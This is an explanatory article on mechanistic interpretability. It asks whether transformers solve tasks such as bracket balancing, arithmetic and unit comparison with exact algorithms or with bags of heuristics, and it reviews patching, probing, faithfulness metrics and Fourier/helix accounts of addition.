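# Heuristics in place of algorithms: how neural networks solve algorithmic tasks

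## Heuristics, algorithms and how to tell them apart inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to improve its answers. Its developers choose the examples and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to reach its answers. For many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody could write such a method. But addition, sorting and tracking the pieces on a game board each have a short, exact procedure that solves every instance. A network can become good at such a task by learning the procedure or in other ways.

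Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, lets researchers examine whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm. The computations they find are often messy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the arithmetic of several language models (networks that predict the next word of a text) to many neurons that implement partial rules, a "bag of heuristics". Other networks contain something close to a textbook procedure. The two kinds of network may score equally well on familiar inputs but can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones.

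### Three ways to check brackets

One algorithmic task is deciding whether a string of brackets balances, with each opening bracket matched to its own later closing bracket. For example, `(())()` balances, but `(()` does not.

A network could do the task by memorizing the answers to the training strings and looking them up. This works only for strings that appeared in training, and there are about a trillion possible strings of forty brackets.

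A unified algorithm is a compact procedure that solves every instance correctly using the same steps. To check whether a string of brackets is balanced, the algorithm reads from left to right and keeps a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced exactly when the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses part of the input and favours the right answer on some inputs without solving the task. For balanced brackets, three such rules are to check that the string starts with an opening bracket, that it ends with a closing one, and that it has equal numbers of each. Every balanced string has all three properties, so a string that lacks any of them must be unbalanced. A network that accepted a string whenever all three held would be using a small bag of heuristics, a set of rules whose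 combined outputs give an answer without a single procedure coordinating them.

The string `())(()` passes all three heuristics because it starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one and has three of each. But it is unbalanced. The third bracket has no opening bracket to match, so the running count goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0.

Strings that fool all three heuristics are rare. The heuristics make no mistakes up to length four, and among the 64 strings of length six they get only `())(()` wrong. At length twenty, 48,620 strings pass all three but only 16,796 of them balance, so about two thirds of the accepted strings are errors. Those errors are only 3% of all strings of that length, so someone who tested the bag of heuristics on random strings would measure 97% accuracy and might well conclude that it had learned to count. Because random strings are mostly unbalanced and easy to judge,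 the test generator in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) builds many balanced strings and then swaps or flips some of their brackets. Constructed tests can still contain clues, however. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes its unbalanced strings by deleting one bracket, so length alone could reveal the answer, and the researchers had to check separately that their models were not using it.

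Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks on a million strings of up to forty brackets. Half of the strings were properly nested and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the totals. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on a thousand strings that had equal totals but were not properly nested. Some networks rejected nearly all of these, others accepted nearly all, and a small cluster answered according to the first bracket alone.

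That last cluster is odd, because judging by the first bracket gives the wrong answer on half of the unbalanced training strings, yet these networks classified the training strings correctly. Li and colleagues suspect a mechanism left over from early training, which the network suppresses on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a network can contain a heuristic and a better rule at the same time.

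### The parts of a transformer

The networks in that experiment were transformers, the design used in today's language models and in most of the cases that follow. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, here, single brackets. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the network have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because the contributions add, a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

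Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens available to it and brings in a weighted mixture of information from their positions. An MLP block works at one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

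After the last layer, the network turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities. A neuron's vector raises some logits and lowers others, which is how heuristics in a language model can "vote" for or against a token.

A transformer could run the bracket count with these parts in two layers. In the first layer, a head at each position spreads its attention evenly over all the brackets so far. If opening brackets carry the value +1 and closing brackets −1, the head's output is their average, which is negative exactly when the running count is negative, and a neuron fires when that happens. In the second layer, a head at the final position checks whether the neuron fired at any position. The first-layer average at the final position is zero exactly when the totals match. The network computes all the counts at once rather than reading from left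 to right. This construction needs two layers, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that none of their one-layer networks learned to check nesting.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. It takes some care to find a circuit and show that it is the right one.

### What the tools can prove

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a quantity, such as a running count, from a network's activations (the values its parts take for a given input). If the probe works, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues class probe results as evidence of what researchers can decode, and as evidence about mechanism only after an intervention.

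The standard intervention is activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can find. Each of the three heuristics gives the same result for `(())()` and `())(()`, so a part that flips the answer when patched between them must carry information about order that the heuristics don't use. If the second string were `)(())(`, the experiment would also find parts that respond only to the first bracket.

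Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of patching also matters. Copying an activation from a good run into a bad one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from bad to good tests whether it is necessary. If an answer needs parts A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing, so A looks irrelevant. A also looks irrelevant when either part is enough and the researcher breaks only A, because B still produces the answer. Language models have this kind of redundancy in backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Patching results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

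Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If performance collapses, the part mattered, but little can be concluded if performance doesn't change. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the unfamiliar strings often changed a lot, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

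They also found heads whose attention singled out the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Networks with such heads usually followed that rule, but for the more common type of head, removing the pattern made the network follow it *better*. A researcher who had inferred the algorithm from the attention pattern would have predicted the behaviour correctly, but for the wrong reason. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows theoretically that even for a restricted two-layer transformer on bracket languages, attention patterns are too flexible to reveal the method by themselves.

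To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains. A common form of the calculation is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

so that 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The number looks more solid than it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same ablation procedure, and showed that small changes of procedure can move the score of a fixed circuit a long way.

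Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the score can also rank circuits wrongly. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated search methods had produced for four language-model tasks. Depending on the method, faithfulness preferred the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Part of the reason is that ablating the rest of the network changes the inputs that the surviving parts receive, and some circuits merely tolerate this better than others. (The yardstick for "less well" itself involved a form of ablation, so the figures compare two imperfect measures.)

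Even a refined score leaves a deeper difficulty, which is that several explanations can fit the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal parts each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Each part alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions, which found several error-free circuits per network, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. Researchers can therefore be right that they found an algorithm in a network even if a different one can also be found there.

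### Four tests for an algorithm

Deciding whether a network uses an algorithm or heuristics requires a standard for what counts as an algorithm, which none of these tools provides. There are at least four such standards, and people tend to conflate them.

The most natural criterion is a short description. The running count takes two lines to state, whatever the length of the string, whereas a bag of heuristics takes a line for every rule and a lookup table takes a line for every string. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use a related numerical measure, the local learning coefficient. It concerns the region of weight settings near a solution whose error stays within some small tolerance, and measures, in bits, how much that region shrinks when the tolerance is halved. A low value means that many changes to the weights don't change the answers. In the Bayesian theory behind the measure,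 when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is favoured. By reweighting the training strings to change the coefficients, Wang and Murfet shifted the proportion of networks that learned nesting rather than equal totals.

They acknowledge that the link between this theory and ordinary training is still a hypothesis. A rule that is short in English may also not be simple for a network. Li and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and is supposed to favour simple solutions. It favoured nesting in two-layer networks and equal totals in networks with one or three layers.

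A network that runs one procedure should also use the same parts on every input. In a bag of heuristics, different inputs should engage different parts, and ablating one part should impair performance only on the inputs its rule covers. For example, if removing a neuron causes errors only on strings that begin with a closing bracket, that neuron implements a heuristic, even if the whole network scores well.

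Another test is whether the network is correct outside its training range, on strings that are longer than any in training or arranged in ways that training never included. This test matters most in practice, and success on it is hard to attribute to a heuristic. Failure is more ambiguous, because a network might use a correct counting algorithm but only be able to represent counts up to twenty.

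Finally, a network's errors can help show which method it uses. Someone who counts brackets and sometimes loses track will make more mistakes on long or deeply nested strings. A bag of heuristics will fail even on strings as short as `())(()`, wherever its rules conflict or happen to agree on the wrong answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, applied this reasoning to questions such as whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m. The exact method converts both to one unit. The seven models they tested did well when the quantities were far apart and poorly when they were close.

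That alone proves little, since a model that converts units imprecisely would also fail on close comparisons. The direction of the preferences is better evidence. For one model comparing metric lengths, the true difference explained about 2% of the variation in its preferences on the close comparisons, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained about 76%.

The four tests can disagree. A network that compares the totals of opening and closing brackets has a short description, can use the same parts every time, and may apply its rule faithfully to strings of any length, but the rule is wrong. The opposite case is a network that uses the heuristic "the first seven brackets contain no more closing than opening ones", along with a similar rule for every other position up to forty. Each rule settles only some strings. Together with the check for equal totals,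 they are right about every string of up to forty brackets, because they state the definition of balance one position at a time. This bag of heuristics is an exact method within its range, but its description is long, it spreads the work over forty separate parts, and it has no rule for position forty-one.

So the distinction is one of degree and depends on how much each part of the network covers. A rule that covers a single string is memorization, one that covers a class of strings is a heuristic, and one that covers all strings is an algorithm. A network may use one mechanism for the first ten positions and separate rules for the rest. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing because their networks' answers fell into clusters instead of spreading out evenly. But networks that gave the same answers by checking nesting could still differ inside. Some had attention heads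 that supported the rule, while others had a different type of head that worked against it.

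## Arithmetic in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J: many neurons with partial rules

Children learn an exact procedure for subtraction. They write one number under the other, work from the right, and borrow when a digit is too small. A language model that answers `226 - 68 =` might run something similar internally. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the method in four models that had no special training in arithmetic. Two were Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and two were older models from the research group EleutherAI, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (The number in a model's name gives its approximate size in billions of weights.)

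Each prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign, with both numbers between 0 and 300. The Llama 3 models have a separate token for every number up to about a thousand, so `226` arrives as one symbol instead of three digits. The answer, 158, is also one token, so the model must produce it in a single pass and can't write down any intermediate steps. The four models differ greatly in how often they succeed:

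| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division here drops the remainder, so half of the division prompts have the answer 0, which inflates the weaker models' scores. The researchers looked for the mechanism using only prompts that a model answers correctly, which include nearly all of Llama3-8B's subtractions but only one in twenty-five of Pythia's. Pythia gets too few subtractions right for anyone to expect a sound algorithm there, so the Llama models are the real test of whether models learn one.

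### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues paired a prompt such as `226 - 68 =` (answer 158) with a random one such as `21 + 17 =` (answer 38), and patched one attention head or MLP block at a time from the second run into the first. If *r* is the original answer, *r′* the other answer, P a probability before patching and P\* the same probability afterwards, the effect is

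E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

For example, if patching raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 2% and lowers that of 158 from 90% to 60%, the two terms are 1 and 0.5, and the effect is 0.75.

Few attention heads had much effect. In Llama3-8B, three heads matter for all four operators. One copies the first number to the final position (the equals sign), one copies the operator and one copies the second number. Blocking earlier information from reaching the positions they copy from made no difference, so each head delivers information about a single token. The two numbers therefore first come together at the equals sign, around layer 16 of 32. Addition, subtraction and division each need about six heads in total, while multiplication needs twenty.

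Before this copying, the first MLP block adds numerical features to each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model then process the combined information at the equals sign.

This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operators. The score is lenient because it compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit. If the right answer is 158, a circuit that ranks it just behind 157 gets the answer wrong but scores almost as high as one that gets it right.

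Linear probes, one for each layer and position, could identify the right answer among a thousand possibilities only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards. From that layer on, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks, so those blocks must be writing the answer.

Patching single neurons narrowed the search further. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. The four operators share many of these neurons, but roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, so the researchers analysed each operator separately. Across 16 layers, that gives 3,200 neurons per operator.

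### What a single neuron contributes

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to find out what the neuron responds to. To see how its output vector affects the answer, they used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into scores for output tokens.

Many neurons had recognisable patterns. In a "direct heuristic", the neuron's response depends on both numbers, and its output vector raises the logits of suitable answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of tokens in that range.

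An indirect heuristic depends on only one number and often adds information for later layers to use. For example, a neuron in layer 16 fires during addition when the first number is small, but the tokens its vector raises most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection with small numbers.

The researchers sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
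| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a given remainder | multiplications involving multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | certain digits have certain values | additions whose result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions such as 74 − 74, where the neuron raises 0 |
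| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small, unrelated set (division only) | divisions whose result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The multiples-of-13 neuron is surprisingly clean. The ten number tokens that it raises most, from 585 to 364, are all multiples of 13.

The researchers then automated the classification. For a rule that covers *k* of the possible prompts, the program takes the *k* prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts how many the rule covers. If the rule covers at least 60% of them, the neuron gets that rule's label, and a neuron can get several labels. For direct heuristics, the program ranks the prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by its effect on the right answer's logit. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator.

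That percentage is somewhat doubtful because the same threshold is strict for narrow rules and loose for broad ones. Only 9% of the possible subtractions have results between 150 and 180, so an overlap of 0.6 with that rule is far above chance. But 56% have results between 0 and 100, so a neuron that fired at random would come close to the threshold for that rule. The list also includes 83 remainder rules for each number and for the result, so every neuron has many chances to match a rule. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of the correct labels, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches and misses by hand.

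People also drew up the list of types, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation. They could not identify a pattern in the 9% of neurons without a label, and some labels fit only roughly. One subtraction neuron is labeled "multiple of 8", but the ten number tokens it raises most are all multiples of 16.

### How partial rules can single out 158

Three rules are enough to answer `226 - 68 =`. One raises the score of every result from 150 to 180, another does so for every result that ends in 8, and the third for every result that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The range rule corresponds to the neuron in layer 24. The other two illustrate types of rules that the researchers found, and the real model uses many more rules.

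Each of these rules can be applied without the borrowing step in the schoolbook method. Rounding the numbers to 230 and 70 gives an estimate of 160, which is enough for the range rule. The last digits, 6 and 8, determine that the result ends in 8. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 for 226 and 2 for 68, so their difference leaves a remainder of 2 (1 − 2 = −1, and adding 3 gives 2).

If each rule adds one point to every answer it favours, the scores come out as follows:

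| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 458 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The range and the last digit together leave 158, 168 and 178, and the remainder rule leaves only 158. The right answer gets the highest logit even though no single rule identifies it. Because the rules' contributions to the logits are added together, their order doesn't matter.

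This method can be accurate. Among any thirty consecutive numbers, exactly one has a given last digit and a given remainder after division by 3. A complete set of rules for last digits, remainders and blocks of thirty would therefore subtract perfectly within the range it covers. Mistakes occur when neurons fire on only some of the prompts their rules cover, or when their effects are too weak or uneven.

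### Removing the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by setting all the neurons labelled with a given rule to zero, which should mainly reduce accuracy on prompts that the rule covers. For each rule, they used 100 prompts that it covered and 100 that it did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. On average, accuracy fell more on the covered prompts.

But it fell by only 29 points, from an average of 95%. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't activate on many of the prompts their rules cover, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Several kinds of rule also support the right answer to each prompt, so the model can still produce it after losing one. In the example above, removing the remainder rule would leave 158 tied with 168 and 178, but any further rule that favoured 158 would break the tie.

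In the other knockout experiment, the researchers listed all the rules that covered each prompt and removed the neurons that fitted those rules best. Accuracy on the prompt dropped sharply, and much further than when they removed the same number of random neurons whose rules did not cover it. In Pythia, removing 25 of these best-fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested.

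Llama3-70B's results were the most similar to Llama3-8B's. Its answers become readable about halfway through the network, at layer 39 of 80. A small share of its late neurons is enough for the task, and removing the neurons for a prompt's rules does more damage than in Pythia or GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have a more developed bag of heuristics. The results are at least evidence that a model with nearly nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B, and 99% accuracy at subtraction and multiplication, can still rely on this kind of neuron.

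The prompt-by-prompt experiment is good evidence that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which problem. It is weaker evidence that nothing coordinates the neurons, because a coordinated procedure could also give each neuron a limited role, and removing the neurons needed for a problem would break that procedure too.

To study why the model sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The neurons' total support for the right token was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong. The researchers had first suspected that these prompts had too few rules, but they had more associated neurons on average.

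This is consistent with a bag of unreliable heuristics, although the gap and the sample are both small. The measurement also covers only the support for the correct token. A model answers wrongly when another token gets a higher logit, so a full explanation would need to include the support for that token too.

### The same neurons in word problems and code

All of these prompts were bare sums, so the neurons could have been specialised for that format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared sums written in symbols with the same calculations written as word problems and as Python code. They used three Llama models with roughly one, three and eight billion weights.

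The format of the problem makes a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B answered 75% of 2,520 multiplications correctly when they were written in symbols, 97% when they were written in code and 65% when they were word problems. The smallest model answered 21% correctly in symbols but 73% in code.

For each format and operator, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second half of the model by their effect on the answer. They used a fast estimate to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidates, then exact patching to select the top 200. Each list for Llama-3-8B contained 3,200 neurons. For each operator, between 733 and 803 neurons, about a quarter of a list, appeared in the lists for all three formats, far more than would be expected by chance.

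When the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the other late MLP neurons with averages, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness, provided that each format's list was long enough (roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer). Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Removing the shared neurons seriously impaired performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and the first half of the model intact throughout, so these results concern only the last part of the calculation.

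The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of them.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its activations. The transfer supports part of this conclusion, since the neurons evidently write answers in a form that works in every format. But because these neurons write the answer, copying their activations is close to copying the answer itself. The successful repairs therefore suggest that something goes wrong at or before these neurons in the failed format. They don't show whether the model prepares the numbers in the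 same way in each format.

The neurons' labels also vary with the format of the problem. When the researchers applied the same classification with the same 0.6 threshold, on average only 31% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats, from 54% for addition down to 20% for multiplication. Shuffled labels still gave far fewer matches, at 5% or less, and a neuron's sets of families usually overlapped between formats. But a neuron that seems to respond to the size of the result in a bare sum may fit a different description in a word problem. The program also found labels for only 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons and 424 of the 768 shared division neurons, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to the shared group.

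### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In arithmetic, the evidence for heuristics comes from individual neurons. In the comparisons of quantities that Sasaki and colleagues studied, it comes mostly from the pattern of the model's preferences. The exact rule is easiest to write with logarithms. If the two numbers are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the sizes of their units are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the margin between the quantities is

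margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

and the first quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 (in base 10) and the units contribute −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. The number favours one answer and the unit favours the other, and they almost cancel.

Sasaki and colleagues varied both differences systematically and found that the errors of a model from the Qwen3 family were concentrated where the two differences nearly cancelled. They fitted simple linear models to the gap between the probabilities the Qwen3 model gave the two answers, to see which information best predicted its preferences.

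The two crude cues described earlier, which number is larger and which unit is larger, keep only the direction of each difference. On close comparisons of metric lengths, the linear models explained 76% of the variation when they used these cues and 6% when they used the sizes of the differences instead. Across comparisons of all difficulties, the figures were 82% and 71%.

The model must use some information about size as well as direction, since its accuracy is high when the quantities are far apart. Direction alone can't distinguish 110 cm against 1.2 m from 300 cm against 1.2 m. In both, the number is larger on the left and the unit is larger on the right, but the correct answers differ. The linear models did slightly better over the full range of questions (84%) when they included coarse size thresholds.

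The researchers also swapped parts of the activations between prompts. They searched for the part that carried the difference between the numbers and the part that carried the difference between the units, took each from a different prompt, and inserted both into the activations for a third. This changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping parts aligned with the two lengths converted to a common unit. Swapping those parts still worked better than chance, so the model also contains some information about the converted lengths.

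These interventions are evidence against a method that converts each quantity first, but they don't show that the model uses a heuristic. The researchers predicted the new answer by adding the inserted number difference to the inserted unit difference, and that sum is exactly the margin in the formula above. An exact procedure could also compare the numbers, compare the units and add the results. The evidence that the model uses a heuristic comes from its preferences on close comparisons.

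### Whether the bag has a structure

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied use neither robust algorithms nor memorization. They caution, however, that all of these models can process several digits as one token. The schoolbook method works on separate digits, so a model that receives digits separately might learn something closer to that method.

Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, reads one digit per token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined it just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. Most of its late MLP neurons responded to the hundreds digits. A group that responded to the tens digits was large for a few layers and then shrank, and no group responded to the units. The researchers suggest that the model works out only the digit it must write next, perhaps with a check for a carry from the digit after it. Producing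 a whole answer such as 158 in one step is a different task, so findings about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

Baeumel and colleagues also found signs that Llama 3 8B works digit by digit, even though it reads each number whole. They identified neurons whose activity depended on the digits in a single place, and copied those neurons' activations from one sum into another. For example, take `347 + 231 = 578` and `261 + 512 = 773`. Copying the activations of the units neurons from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit of the answer, giving 573. For additions, only the intended digit changed in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

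These success rates are mixed, and the groups are large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Carrying is also a problem for any claim that the model performs column addition. When the copied units digits should have carried one into the tens, the model mostly changed the last digit without adding the carry, so some other part of the network must handle it.

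Still, Baeumel and colleagues propose, on what they call preliminary evidence, that the heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits. Among the neurons most sensitive to each digit, they found many of the same kinds of rule. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. Under this reading, a range rule roughly sets the first digit, and an even-number rule helps set the last.

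Telling a loose collection of rules from an organised scheme requires looking at how the neurons fit together, because the labels of individual neurons could be the same in both. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. It found 28 neurons in a single layer that fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and removing them cut accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. On its own, a neuron in the first group is a heuristic for odd or even results, but a model that added numbers by rotating them around circles would also need regular groups like these.

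## Addition by rotation and by parallel pathways: rival accounts of the same skill

A dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, shows how rotation can add numbers. For the number 36, the hand points to 6, because the dial shows only the last digit. Adding 59 turns the hand through five full circles and nine more marks, so it stops at 5, the last digit of 95. On a dial with a hundred marks, the same addition moves the hand from 36 to 95.

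A network can store a dial position as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the hand's angle. This pair is called a Fourier feature, and its period is the number of marks on the dial. Several dials work better than one. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on a dial with 100 marks, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on a dial with ten marks, but that dial can't distinguish 95 from 85.

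### Slow and fast waves in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found signs of this method in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly, then used the logit lens to read a provisional answer from each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it. For 15 + 93, one MLP block raised the logits of all even numbers, which favoured 108 over 107 and 109.

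The scores that a block gives to all the possible answers form a curve, which the researchers broke down into waves. Slow waves, with periods above about ten, favour numbers of roughly the right size. Fast waves favour numbers with the right remainder, and the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers filtered each kind of wave out of the blocks' outputs and measured the accuracy that remained:

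| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP blocks therefore supply the size of the answer, while attention supplies most of the remainders. The errors caused by removing each part fit this division. Removing the MLP blocks' slow waves tended to make the model miss by 10, 50 or 100 but get the last digit right. Removing attention's fast waves made it miss by less than 6.

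The circles seem to come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design only on addition, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy. It showed no strong fast waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained in this way reached only 54%. When they gave it the number vectors of a model already trained on text, and kept those vectors fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

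The extra training on sums still affects what we can conclude about language models from these results. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-2-XL without it and measured 8% accuracy on small sums and 0% on large ones. However, Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no such training, after putting four worked examples in the prompt.

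### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circular representations of numbers in models that had not been further trained on addition. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The first two figures are far above the 23% and 30% that Nikankin and colleagues measured, but Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added an instruction to each prompt.

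Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the residual stream at a number *a* has approximately the form

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list in brackets has nine entries, one for a straight line and two for each circle. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted by regression, converts them into a vector as long as the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, like the thread of a screw, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

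To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran it on pairs of sums with different first numbers, such as 36 + 59 and 12 + 59. They patched the helix's approximation of the activation for 36 into the second run and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation, or only its first nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the rise at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

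| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, without remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real activation's effect. The circles alone score 6.83, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

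The last three rows are evidence against any claim that the helix is the only way GPT-J represents numbers. Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating *a*, yet the helix recovers 68% of the effect, so the activation must contain something else that identifies the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may have additional structure for tasks other than addition.

The rotation account includes circles because a line alone is too imprecise. A line fit GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 closely, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

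### How GPT-J builds the sum

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, it adds in four stages:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

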